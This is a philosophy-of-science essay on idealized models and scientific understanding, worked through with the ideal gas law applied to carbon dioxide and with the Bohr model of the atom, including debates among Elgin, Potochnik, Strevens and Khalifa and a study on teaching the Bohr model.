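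Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects more generally to dividing a model into accurate parts that account for its success and inaccurate parts that are harmless. If the parts depend on one another, nobody can test a false assumption by changing it alone.

Luo and Chua accept much of this. They agree that nobody can check a model against a complete description of the world, because nobody has one. But they think the critics set the standard too high. On their account, de-idealization means showing that a model is close enough, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions. They also don't want people to give up a simple model after checking it. An engineer can keep using v = gt if they know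 how far off it can be.

They describe several ways to make such a check, with examples from physics. The most exact is to vary a number within one family of models, as with k for the ball. Luo and Chua's own example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

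adds a number a for the attraction between molecules and a number b for their size. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law, and the equation also shows when they matter little, which is at low pressure and high temperature.

When there is no such number to vary, scientists can look for the same feature in a different kind of model. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularity. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise without the symmetry, but they defined a singularity instead as a place where the path of a particle or light ray ends. Luo and Chua count this as a successful check because the two definitions are continuous with each other. But the check is weaker than the one for the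 ball, since the definitions do not always coincide. The proof also assumed that gravity could trap light within a closed surface, and mathematicians later had to show that such surfaces can form.

Scientists can also support a false assumption by analogy with another field. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only by assuming that space and time are flat infinitely far from the source. Luo and Chua report an argument by Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli that radio waves have a similar problem. Close to an aerial, nobody can cleanly separate the wave from the rest of the field, but far away the separation works well enough, and the waves clearly deliver energy. Gravitational waves weaken with distance in the same way, and in a well-known thought experiment they would make beads slide along a rod and heat it by friction. Luo and Chua concede that people can dispute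 how similar the two kinds of wave are physically. Of their examples, this analogy gives the least direct support, because the more realistic model describes a different phenomenon.

The remaining method is to keep comparing a model with measurements and see whether each improvement brings it closer to them. The long axis of the Moon's orbit turns by about 3 degrees a month, but the first calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only half of that. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut at first proposed changing the law. He then added more terms to the calculation and found that they supplied the missing half. He could tell from the gap that something was wrong, but not whether it was the law or the calculation.

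Measurements also changed physicists' opinion of the Ising model, which represents a fluid near its critical point as a grid of sites that are either full or empty. Physicists used to joke that people who worked on it had caught "the Ising disease", until new experiments became available in the 1960s. One test was of a number describing how pressure varies with volume at the critical temperature. Older theories gave 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and the experiments suggested 4.2. Luo and Chua count this in the model's favour, although it missed by 1.0 and its rivals by 1.2. They give more weight to later, better calculations and experiments, which narrowed the gap for this number and several others. By contrast, physicists gave up the Bohr model of the atom partly because some of its disagreements with experiment persisted.

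McMullin might have dismissed such agreement as merely "saving the appearances". Luo and Chua reply that a wrong model rarely keeps improving across many kinds of experiment, though they accept that a stricter reader may call this testing rather than de-idealization. By their broad standard, physicists check their idealizations far more often than Potochnik suggests. But all their examples come from physics, where researchers can often tell from theory what to correct, and measurements can be extremely precise. Economists who doubt Knight's economic man have no number like k to adjust and no behavioural data as regular as the Moon's motion.

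## The ideal gas law: can a false assumption give understanding?

Luo and Chua use the van der Waals equation to check the ideal gas law. Philosophers mostly agree on the result, but veritists and their critics disagree about whether the law's false assumptions add to people's understanding of gases or only help them reach truths.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

combines Boyle's law with the observation that, at a fixed pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature and to the amount of gas. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. No real gas has such molecules.

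The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

corrects both assumptions. Attraction (a) lowers the pressure, and the size of the molecules (b) raises it. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·litre² per mole² and b is about 0.043 litres per mole. One mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the two equations give these pressures (1 bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere):

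| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.99 bar | 4.89 bar | 2% |
| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

The van der Waals figure for one litre comes from

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V² = 26.05 − 3.64 = 22.41 bar.

The size of the molecules adds 1.1 bar to the ideal figure, and their attraction subtracts 3.6 bar. Correcting only for size gives 26.1 bar, which is less accurate than the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation is also idealized, and the measured pressure, about 22.0 bar, is slightly lower than it predicts.

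### Where the false assumption enters

Statistical mechanics derives the law from the same kind of sum over states that physicists use for boiling water:

Z = sum of e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy of a state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the molecules ignore one another, the number of positions open to each is proportional to the volume V, wherever the others are. Two molecules then have a number of joint positions proportional to V², and N molecules have a number proportional to V^N. Z is therefore V^N multiplied by something that does not depend on the volume. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with volume. The logarithm of V^N is N log V, which grows at the rate N/V, so

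P = NkT/V.

This is the ideal gas law, because Nk equals nR. If the molecules affect one another, the positions available to each depend on where all the others are, and the calculation no longer splits into N simple parts.

Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, use this derivation to show that the law should not be confused with the assumptions behind it. The law mentions only pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, so it can be nearly true of a real gas. The derivation also assumes that molecules do not interact, which is much harder to call nearly true. "It's three o'clock" is nearly true at 3:01 because it is off by only a minute, but the assumption is wrong about far more than a few molecules. It even conflicts with the rest of the derivation, since molecules that never affected one another could not settle down to a common temperature.

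In 25 litres, the interactions change the pressure by less than one per cent. But the derivation assumes that there are no interactions at all, rather than that their effect on the pressure is small.

### Falsehoods that display a pattern

Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. Her definition, quoted in Colombo's review of her book *True Enough*, requires that the inaccuracy not stop a representation from serving its function in inquiry. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) makes the stronger claim that models can give people access to features of the world because they are inaccurate.

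She explains this by comparing a model to a paint sample. The sample has a certain colour and draws attention to it, while the buyer ignores its size and shape. She calls this exemplification. Similarly, the ideal gas model displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases share, and leaves out attraction between molecules. If the model's results hold for a real gas, users can conclude that this attraction is negligible at the precision they need. They can then think of the real gas as an ideal gas with distortions.

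A model may also exaggerate. Textbooks often draw the Earth's orbit as a long, narrow ellipse, although its two axes are almost equal. According to Elgin, such a drawing is correct if readers take from it only that the orbit is an ellipse. A reader who took the shape literally would be badly misled.

It might seem better always to use the most accurate equation available. For gases this is the virial equation,

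PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …,

in which B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for groups of three, and so on. Physicists can make it more precise by adding terms. Elgin objects that people who see the extra terms will assume that they matter. She appeals to a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a speaker should not give more information than the purpose requires, and argues that it applies to thinking as well as to talking. A speaker could avoid the misunderstanding by adding that the extra terms matter only when the gas is dense. This would also tell the listener when PV = nRT fails, so the case against the longer equation is weaker than it first looks.

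Potochnik emphasizes patterns of cause and effect that too much detail would hide. Biologists and political scientists both use game theory to explain how cooperation can benefit all involved, from bacteria to governments. They assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores how genes work. An explanation that included the genetics of one species would be more accurate about that species, but it would no longer apply to governments. Potochnik argues that the false assumption is also informative, because it indicates that the real system of inheritance does not prevent the pattern.

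Elgin and Potochnik disagree about why people need such falsehoods. Potochnik thinks people need them because the world is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this makes models sound like spectacles, which correct a defect, when they are more like telescopes or calculus, which extend what anyone can do. She writes in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, an abstract for a 2018 conference, that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns in fluids or populations.

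### Three arguments from scientific practice

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that veritism leaves three features of science unexplained.

Scientists keep idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available. For example, they still use the ideal gas law about 150 years after van der Waals published his equation. This makes sense if the purpose of explanations includes making a pattern clear, but it looks like a mistake if they should be as true as possible.

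Scientists also give several accounts of the same thing. One biologist explains cooperation by its benefits and another by the genes involved, and usually nobody tries to merge the two accounts. Potochnik thinks that scientists who sought only truth should move towards a single detailed account.

Explanations also depend on the interests of the people who give them, because different questions require different simplifications. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle early in areas burned by wildfire, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. A researcher could ask how access to resources drives this pattern, why only some western bluebirds become colonizers, or whether interbreeding matters.

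Veritists have a good answer to the points about multiple accounts and interests. People with different interests ask different questions, so their answers would leave out different details even if everything they said were true. It is harder to explain in this way why scientists still use the ideal gas law, since it can answer the same question as the more accurate equation. A veritist can say that they keep it because it saves effort. Potochnik claims only that her own view explains these features more easily, not that veritism is untenable.

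### Factors that make no difference

Strevens thinks idealizations can improve an explanation without misrepresenting anything that matters to it. He holds that a causal explanation should identify the difference-makers. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, repeats Strevens's example of a baseball that breaks a window while the players are shouting. The ball and the shouts both make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether it breaks. Someone who described the players as silent would still be right about why the window broke.

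Strevens applies this idea to gases, and philosophers have since applied it to simplified explanations of machine decisions. According to the blog post *Idealisations in Economics*, he points out that the standard explanation of Boyle's law uses a model in which molecules never collide. In carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure, each molecule collides billions of times a second. But on average, collisions knock as many molecules towards a wall as away from it, so they leave the pressure unchanged. Saying that the molecules never collide is a vivid way of saying that collisions do not matter to the pressure. In a passage that Ross quotes, Strevens calls such an explanation "superior to its veridical counterpart".

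A factor can make a difference to a quantity's exact value but not to its rough value. In 25 litres, attraction lowers the pressure by 0.6 per cent, so it makes no difference to the fact that the pressure is about 1 bar. In one litre it lowers the pressure by 3.6 bar, and any explanation of why a gauge shows 22 bar instead of 25 has to mention it. Strevens's test therefore can't be applied until someone has specified how precise the explanation should be.

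Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, objects that scientists often distort factors that they know make a difference, as in models of fluids, magnets and natural selection. Doyle and colleagues describe the case of liquid helium. If physicists treat it as a gas of non-interacting particles, they can predict that it changes abruptly at a little over 3 K. Helium does change, at 2.17 K, into a liquid that flows without friction. The atoms in a liquid affect one another, yet the false model correctly predicted a change. Strevens could answer that the interactions make a difference to the temperature of the change but not to whether it happens. Showing this would require a more accurate model, because physicists can't work out the effects of the interactions from a model that omits them.

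In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik accepts that idealizations distort difference-makers and thinks they should when those factors are unimportant to the researcher's immediate interests. This is her clearest disagreement with Strevens, who thinks that once someone has fixed exactly what needs explaining, the facts determine which factors an explanation may distort, whereas Potochnik thinks this also depends on what the researcher cares about.

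Elgin mostly agrees with Strevens about gases, but not about the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Strevens considers these equations an incomplete explanation because they do not show how any particular pair of species regulates its numbers. Elgin replies that the same pattern appears in cheetahs and gazelles, in starfish and molluscs, and even in predatory lenders and needy borrowers. Separate accounts of each pair would be more complete, but they would hide what the pairs have in common.

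Hot carbon dioxide creates a problem for both philosophers. By the van der Waals equation, the effects of molecular size and attraction between molecules nearly cancel at about 1,030 K, though the measured temperature is considerably lower. In one litre at 1,030 K, the equation gives an increase in pressure of 3.8 bar from size and a decrease of 3.6 bar from attraction, so the ideal gas law is right to within 0.2 per cent. Someone who followed Elgin's reasoning would conclude from the law's success that attraction is negligible, when it lowers the pressure by about 4 per cent.

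The result of Strevens's test depends on how one counts the factors. Leaving out attraction alone changes the predicted pressure noticeably, and so does leaving out size alone, but leaving out both does not. "Interactions make no difference" is therefore true if size and attraction count as one factor and false if they count as two. Miller's weather reports had a similar problem, because the number of errors in them depended on the choice of words.

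### Is the false part only convenient?

Kareem Khalifa's 2017 book, as Potochnik summarizes it, allows explanations to be slightly false. People understand something when they believe an approximately true explanation of it, and idealizations are scaffolding that helps them reach one. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, develop this into an argument against Elgin and Strevens, with the ideal gas law as their main example:

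1. Setting the forces between molecules to zero makes the calculation easier and makes it more obvious that the forces do not matter.
2. The virial equation leads to the same conclusion without the falsehood. When the gas is thin, V is large and the correction terms are tiny.
3. The idealization works only because those terms are tiny. If they were large, it would wrongly suggest that the forces were irrelevant.

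They infer that the false part adds only convenience, and that understanding comes from what the simple and accurate models have in common. The carbon dioxide figures fit this well. The van der Waals equation gives B as about −0.10 litres per mole, so B/V is −0.004 in 25 litres and −0.10 in one litre. Someone who knows B can see why the ideal gas law works for the larger volume and how badly it fails for the smaller one.

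Sullivan and Khalifa apply the same argument to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling imagined two kinds of people on a board, who move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model ignores the cost of moving and the laws that kept some American cities segregated, but later studies using survey data found that people's real preferences do contribute to segregation. If all segregation had come from prejudice and racist institutions, the model would not have identified a cause of segregation in any actual city. The surveys, rather than the model's false assumptions, provide the evidence that preferences contribute to segregation.

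Khalifa had earlier argued for the other side in *Non-Factive Understanding*, a paper he wrote with Doyle and two others. The paper compares the two derivations of the ideal gas law and finds that neither is better overall. The idealized derivation is easier and shows more clearly that interactions are irrelevant, while the virial derivation shows more clearly why. The paper also argues that if more accuracy always meant more understanding, scientists would have no reason to keep developing other gas equations, since they can already derive the virial equation.

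Doyle and colleagues further object that deriving the ideal gas law from the virial equation also requires an idealization, the thermodynamic limit, as in the case of boiling water. This seems to be a mistake. The correction terms depend on the gas's density, so enlarging the gas at the same density leaves them unchanged. They shrink as the gas gets thinner, and in 25 litres they already come to less than half a per cent.

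Elgin's side can reply that making something obvious is part of helping people understand it. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that prejudice and illusion can also make things obvious. They imagine people who notice that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only after accepting a silly story in which gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any scientific value, so helping somebody notice a truth is not enough. But nobody could derive a law from this story, whereas physicists can derive PV = nRT in a few lines by assuming that molecules don't interact.

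Sullivan and Khalifa also suggest that people who feel they understand a gas better through the simple model are confusing understanding the model with understanding the gas. They grant that a model may help scientists understand a gas only if the scientists can follow it, and that sometimes scientists can follow only the idealized model. For those scientists, the falsehood is then necessary in practice. The remaining dispute is whether to call it part of their understanding or a convenience they cannot do without.

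### A means to understanding or a part of it

Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, accepts that falsehoods can be valuable because they are false, but denies that they are ever part of anyone's understanding. People work with the falsehood and extract truths from it, and those truths become part of their understanding.

Spagnesi's *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models* quotes a stricter version from Christopher Pincock. Each idealization must be partly true, and there must be a derivation that uses those partial truths, contains nothing false, and reaches the same explanation. For carbon dioxide in 25 litres, one could replace "the molecules do not interact" with "interactions change the pressure by less than one per cent". The argument would then contain nothing false, and its conclusion would be that PV equals nRT to within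 one per cent.

Potochnik argues that idealizations do more than prepare the way for understanding. A game theorist who assumes that successful strategies spread has represented inheritance as simpler than it is, and people can learn something about inheritance from the success of that representation. Lawler could reply that they learn a truth, namely that the details of inheritance do not affect the pattern. Another possible reply is that the ideal gas law is strictly true of a pattern that gases follow. Potochnik agrees, but says that scientists set out to explain gases, and no real gas consists of points that do not interact.

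Spagnesi raises a different difficulty for views like Lawler's and Pincock's. People could extract truths from an unreliable astrological model that happened to yield true explanations, but only by luck, and few would call it a source of understanding. Spagnesi therefore argues that a scientific model must also serve as a standard with which people systematically compare real things. The ideal gas law does this well. PV/nRT is exactly 1 for an ideal gas, about 0.996 for carbon dioxide in 25 litres and about 0.90 in one litre, and the shortfall from 1 shows how much the interactions matter.

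Ross is concerned with learners who do not know that what they have heard is false. Elgin gives the example of a child who believes that humans descended from apes, although strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. This child seems to understand evolution better than one who believes that humans came from butterflies. Ross attributes the improvement to true beliefs that come with the false one, such as that humans have non-human ancestors. Among children who believe that humans descended from apes, one who thinks it happened gradually understands evolution better than one who thinks it happened overnight. If a child already had all the related true beliefs, adding the false one would not help. Likewise, a student who hears that gas molecules do not interact may learn that pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and that squeezing a gas makes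 them hit more often.

Some of this disagreement may be verbal. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* (2021) argues that Elgin's falsehoods are best seen as tools for reaching truths that a model partly contains. Doyle and colleagues think that falsehoods do provide understanding, but add that true belief could still be what ultimately makes understanding valuable.

### An agreed requirement and six rules

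Potochnik notes that both sides accept that some accuracy is required, and she applies this requirement to the model as a whole. According to Colombo, Elgin requires a "tether" that connects an account to the facts. None of them sets a general limit on error. On any of these views, the 11 per cent error in one litre could be acceptable for one question and not for another.

They still disagree about whether the falsehood itself contributes to understanding, and about who or what decides which factors an explanation may distort. Each account suggests a rule for answering questions, although these philosophers were writing about science.

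| Account | An answer may contain a falsehood if … |
|---|---|
| Elgin | it displays a feature that the real thing shares and that matters to the question |
| Potochnik | it reveals a pattern that the asker cares about, even if it distorts a difference-maker |
| Strevens | it distorts only factors that make no difference to what the asker wants explained |
| Khalifa (2017) | the asker ends up believing an approximately true explanation |
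| Sullivan and Khalifa | it is convenient and a more accurate account supports the same conclusion |
| Lawler and Pincock | the asker can get truths from it without relying on the falsehood |

The rules agree about simple cases. For the gas in 25 litres, they all allow "The pressure is about 1 bar, almost as if the molecules ignored one another." They all rule out the ideal gas law when its error matters to the person asking. Suppose a home brewer finds that the pressure in a one-litre bottle of carbon dioxide is 22.4 bar and wants to know how much gas is left. The ideal gas law gives about 40 grams, but the van der Waals equation gives 44.

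The rules can conflict when applied to explanations. Suppose the bottle warms from 300 K to 330 K and the pressure rises by about 12 per cent. A friend explains that the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and assumes that they don't interact with one another. This explanation accounts for a rise of 10 per cent. For Strevens, the friend has explained why the pressure rose but not why it rose by 12 per cent, because attraction between the molecules accounts for the rest. Potochnik could accept the answer as explaining the whole rise if the brewer cares only about the effect of heat. The friend could satisfy both by saying that warming explains most of the rise and that attraction between the molecules makes it slightly larger.

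Elgin would recommend the ideal gas law even to a physicist who can follow the virial equation without effort, because the simpler law displays the pattern. Sullivan and Khalifa's only reason to prefer the simpler law is convenience, which doesn't apply to this physicist. For a beginner who can't follow the virial equation, both views favour the ideal gas law.

The wording of an answer also matters. "Gas molecules do not attract one another" is not even approximately true, so on Khalifa's 2017 view a beginner who believes it does not yet have a satisfactory explanation. Ross would count any truths the beginner learned in the process toward understanding. Elgin distinguishes believing a falsehood from accepting it for a limited purpose, and a beginner can accept it in this way only after learning that it is false. "At this pressure, the molecules behave almost as if they did not attract one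 another" satisfies all three views and is only a few words longer.

Ross suspects that a false belief reduces understanding only when it keeps someone from believing something true. The belief that gas molecules never attract one another can do this. At 300 K, carbon dioxide liquefies at about 67 bar, which is how a fire extinguisher holds so much of it. Without attraction between its molecules, it would stay a gas at any pressure. A student who had learned that there is no attraction could not explain the liquid in the extinguisher. Adding the qualifier "at this pressure" would at least give the student a reason to ask what happens at a higher one.

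## The Bohr atom: a false picture in research and in the classroom

A thin gas exerts almost the same pressure as it would if its molecules did not interact. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom is a harder case. In the model, an electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the Sun. The electron in an ordinary hydrogen atom does not move this way, yet the model gives the atom's energies almost exactly, and many people learn it at school as a description of what atoms are like.

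### From an orbit to a red line

Bohr began with ordinary mechanics. The nucleus attracts the electron with a force A/r², where r is the distance between them and A is a constant. This force holds an electron of mass m and speed v on its circle:

A/r² = mv²/r.

The electron's energy of motion plus its electrical energy then comes to −A/2r. The minus sign means that pulling the electron free would require adding A/2r of energy.

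So far the circle could have any size. Bohr added a rule that the electron's angular momentum, mvr, must be a whole number n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. Svidzinsky, Scully and Herschbach (2014), in *Bohr's molecular model, a century later*, report that he considered it hopeless to try to justify such a rule. Together with the equation above, it allows only certain orbits and energies:

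r = n² × 0.053 nanometres

E = −13.6 ÷ n² electronvolts

An electronvolt (eV) is a small unit of energy that physicists use for atoms. Bohr also assumed that the atom gives off light only when the electron drops to a lower level, and the light carries away the difference in energy. A drop from the third level to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 eV, which is red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Hydrogen does glow at that wavelength. This spectral line belongs to the Balmer series, the set of lines produced by drops to the second level. Physicists had measured these lines long before anyone could explain them.

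The model also accounted for facts that Bohr had not used to build it. Astronomers had seen 33 lines of the Balmer series, but physicists had seen only 12 in the laboratory. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) connects Bohr's explanation to the size of the orbits, which grows with n². The twelfth line starts from level 14, where the orbit is about 21 nanometres across, and the 33rd starts from level 35, where it is about 130 nanometres. Atoms that large need a thinner gas than the laboratories were using.

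Other lines in starlight fitted the hydrogen formula only if n could be a number like 3.5. Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes every energy four times as large. A drop from level 7 to level 4 in helium therefore releases the same 2.29 eV as a drop from "level 3.5" to level 2 in hydrogen. A colleague in Manchester soon found the lines in pure helium. When the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the factor was slightly more than four, Bohr dropped his assumption that the nucleus stays still and calculated a factor of 4.0016, which agreed with the measurements.

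### Right energies, wrong orbit

By 1926 quantum mechanics had replaced the orbit with a cloud of probability, which gives the chance of finding the electron in each place.

| | Bohr's model | Quantum mechanics or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of hydrogen's lowest state | −13.6 eV | −13.6 eV |
| Electron's distance from the nucleus in that state | always 0.053 nm | any distance, most often near 0.053 nm |
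| Shape of the atom in that state | flat ring | sphere |
| Electron's orbital angular momentum in that state | h/2π | zero |
| Energy needed to remove one electron from helium | 28.8 eV | 24.6 eV |

A measurement of the electron's distance from the nucleus would be within 10 per cent of Bohr's figure only about one time in nine, and more than twice Bohr's figure about one time in four.

Bohr's value for the angular momentum, h/2π, can't count as approximately right, because the correct value is zero. Yet an experiment seemed to confirm it. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach measured the magnetism of silver atoms and got a result within 10 per cent of the value for an electron circling with that angular momentum. Physicists hailed this as compelling evidence for the model. As Svidzinsky and colleagues explain, the magnetism came from the electron's spin, which nobody had yet discovered.

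Improving the model did not reveal that its orbits were false either. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits and added Einstein's relativity, which explained why some of hydrogen's lines are really groups of lines very close together. Luo and Chua count this as a successful de-idealization because it showed that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity. But Sommerfeld's formula for the energies is the same one that quantum mechanics later gave, in Paul Dirac's theory of 1928, which has no orbits. McMullin argued that when corrections to a model succeed, the model probably resembles the real thing. Sommerfeld's correction succeeded even though the electron does not orbit the nucleus. The two theories share some mathematical structure, so their agreement may not be pure luck, but it is not evidence that the orbits are real.

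Helium was where the model failed most visibly. Bohr put its two electrons at opposite ends of a circle. The nucleus attracts each one with a force of 2A/r², and the other electron, at a distance of 2r, repels it with a force of A/4r². Each electron therefore moves as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge 1.75, and the energy of the whole atom is

−2 × 13.6 × 1.75² = −83.3 eV.

The true figure is −79.0 eV, so the model's error is about 5 per cent, which *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) calls "surprisingly close". But physicists were trying to predict the energy needed to remove one electron, which is the difference between the energy of the atom and that of the ion left behind. The model gets the ion's energy right, at −54.4 eV, so the whole error of about 4 eV carries over to this much smaller quantity. *On Langmuir's periodic orbit* (Cieliebak, Frauenfelder and Schwingenheuer,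 2021) gives the prediction as 28.8 eV and the measurement of the time as 25.4 eV, an error of 13 per cent. Against today's value of 24.6 eV, the error is 17 per cent.

Refining the orbits did not help. John Van Vleck tried a version in which the two orbits cross at an angle and got 20.7 eV, after what *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) describes as tedious effort. *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007) points out that the most elaborate calculations of the atom's total energy were about as far off as Bohr's, in the other direction. Werner Heisenberg reached 25.6 eV, which was within the experimenters' margin of error, but their measurement was itself about 3 per cent too high. He also had to use half-integers where Bohr's rule required whole numbers, and Bohr rejected the idea.

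Wolfgang Pauli had even less success with the simplest molecule, two protons that share one electron. He calculated an energy of about −7 eV. A hydrogen atom and a separate proton have a total energy of −13.6 eV, so by his calculation the molecule should fall apart, but it is stable.

### Can a fiction explain the spectrum?

A slide in the University of Illinois' *Physics 102* course describes the Bohr model as "complete nonsense" that happens to get some numbers right for simple atoms. But the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, quoted in Lawler and Sullivan's *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, claims that the model "does genuinely explain the Balmer series".

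Bokulich calls such models explanatory fictions. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, sets out her three conditions for an explanation of this kind:

- It uses a scientific model.
- The model correctly shows how the thing explained would have differed if conditions had been different.
- Scientists can state where the model applies, and can show that the case falls within those limits.

Bohr's model of hydrogen does well on the second condition. In the model, doubling the charge of the nucleus makes the energies four times as large, as they are in the helium ion. Replacing the electron with a muon, which is about 207 times as heavy, makes the energies about 186 times as large if the model includes the motion of the nucleus, and this is also correct. On the third condition, quantum mechanics shows that the energy formula holds for atoms with one electron but not for neutral helium.

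Strevens and others deny that the false parts of a model can explain anything. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, traces this view to the idea that explanations are things in the world, such as the ball that breaks a window, which would rule out an orbit that doesn't exist. But people call explanations good or bad, and it makes no sense to call a ball itself a bad explanation. Bokulich concludes that explanations are representations, and that a false one can work if it captures the right pattern of dependence. In her example, Newton's explanation of the tides relies on a gravitational force that Einstein's theory doesn't contain, but it still correctly shows how the tides would change if the Moon were heavier.

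Bokulich's best evidence from atoms comes from Rydberg atoms, in which one electron is so highly excited that it has almost escaped. In these atoms the quantum number n is large, and Bohr's values for the radius and energy are nearly right. In the mid-1980s researchers in Bielefeld studied highly excited hydrogen in a strong magnetic field and found an irregular pattern of lines. When they converted the pattern from energies into times, it matched orbits on which an imaginary electron obeying classical mechanics would leave the nucleus and return to it. In the late 1990s another group reconstructed such orbits from the spectrum of lithium in an electric field. Nobody thinks the orbits are real. Bokulich wants a view of them that is "something less than a full-blown realism" but doesn't dismiss them as a calculating trick.

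Bokulich's conditions may admit too much. Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson worried in 2010 that Ptolemy's astronomy would pass, because its circles upon circles can also be used to work out where a planet would appear under different conditions. Bokulich can exclude it by the third condition, since no accepted theory licenses those circles as an explanation of how planets move. Her account therefore depends heavily on that condition, which Schindler (2013) attacks in *Explanatory fictions*. He argues that the orbits explain nothing if nothing justifies them, and that if quantum mechanics does justify them, then quantum mechanics seems to provide the explanation and the orbits only help with the calculations. Schindler calls her account unworkable as it stands.

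James Nguyen's objection, which Zorzato also reports, is narrower and seems to deserve more weight here. A fiction may explain why hydrogen emits red light at 656 nanometres by pointing to the rule its energies follow, 13.6/n². But it can't explain why the energies follow that rule unless somebody reinterprets the fiction as an accurate description of something real, and then it is no longer a fiction.

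Bohr's model contains some truths that help with the first question. Atoms have fixed energy states, the lowest state does not radiate, and light carries off the energy difference between two states. These three claims passed into quantum mechanics, and together with the energy rule they account for every line in the Balmer series without any reference to orbits. Lawler and Sullivan would probably say that the model led physicists to an explanation without being one. They make this point about honeybees, which fly home with their honey stomachs only partly full. The explanation is that the bees maximize energy efficiency. Biologists found it using a model with an unlimited population of bees, but the unlimited population is not part of the explanation.

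Bohr needed the orbit to answer the second question, why the energies have those values, and his answer was wrong. Strevens accepts falsehoods that mark a factor as making no difference, but the orbit isn't one of them, because Bohr's calculation of the energies starts from it.

Svidzinsky and colleagues describe a link between the two theories that complicates this verdict. If one rewrites the basic equation of quantum mechanics for a space with more and more dimensions, Bohr's energy formula appears in the limit, and so does his model of the hydrogen molecule. Bohr calculated that it would take 2.86 eV to pull the molecule's two atoms apart. The true figure is 4.75 eV, and a first correction for the finite number of dimensions raises his result to 4.50 eV. Bokulich has argued that Bohr's model can't be turned into quantum mechanics by correcting it, but this work suggests that for some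 purposes it can. It doesn't support the orbits, though, because the electrons don't move in a space with infinitely many dimensions.

### Lies to children

Teachers who know that electrons do not orbit may still have reasons to draw orbits. In *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart used the phrase "lies to children" for false statements like this, which prepare a child for a more accurate explanation that the child cannot yet follow. They popularized the phrase in *The Science of Discworld* (1999), written with the novelist Terry Pratchett.

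Elgin defends the child who believes that humans descended from apes in much the same way. On this defence, the falsehood is acceptable as a stage on the way to a better view. (Many biologists would call the ancestor that humans share with other great apes an ape as well, so the child's real mistake may be to imagine it as one of the apes in a zoo.)

Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, uses the same example to argue that an explanation can be good without being strictly correct. But Kim warns that if usefulness were enough, a company could offer doctors a "hypnotizing" explanation that made them trust an AI's diagnoses. Kim therefore requires that an explanation be reasonably accurate and that the listener be able to work out, other than by luck, what would happen if things were different. To test this, one could ask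 the child whether there would still be people if the ancestors of today's chimpanzees and gorillas had died out a million years ago. There would, because the human line had separated from theirs long before. A child who imagines that chimpanzees turned into people would probably say no.

### Does the Bohr model get in the way?

Researchers have tried to find out whether a false picture prepares students for a better one. In 1992 the German researchers Fischler and Lichtfeldt reported that the Bohr model was an obstacle and "should be avoided". They had developed a school course in quantum physics that left the model out, and taught it in 11 classes while 14 other classes followed a more standard course. About 100 students in each group explained why atoms are stable. In the new course 68 per cent referred to the uncertainty principle, compared with 7 per cent in the standard one. The researchers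 judged that 67 per cent of the students in the new course and 2 per cent of those in the standard one had changed their ideas satisfactorily or completely.

The differences are huge, but it is hard to tell what caused them. In *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007) object that Fischler and Lichtfeldt did not describe the standard course or explain how they graded changes in students' ideas. The two courses may have differed in much more than their treatment of the Bohr model. The question about stability also favours students whose teachers had presented the uncertainty principle as the answer.

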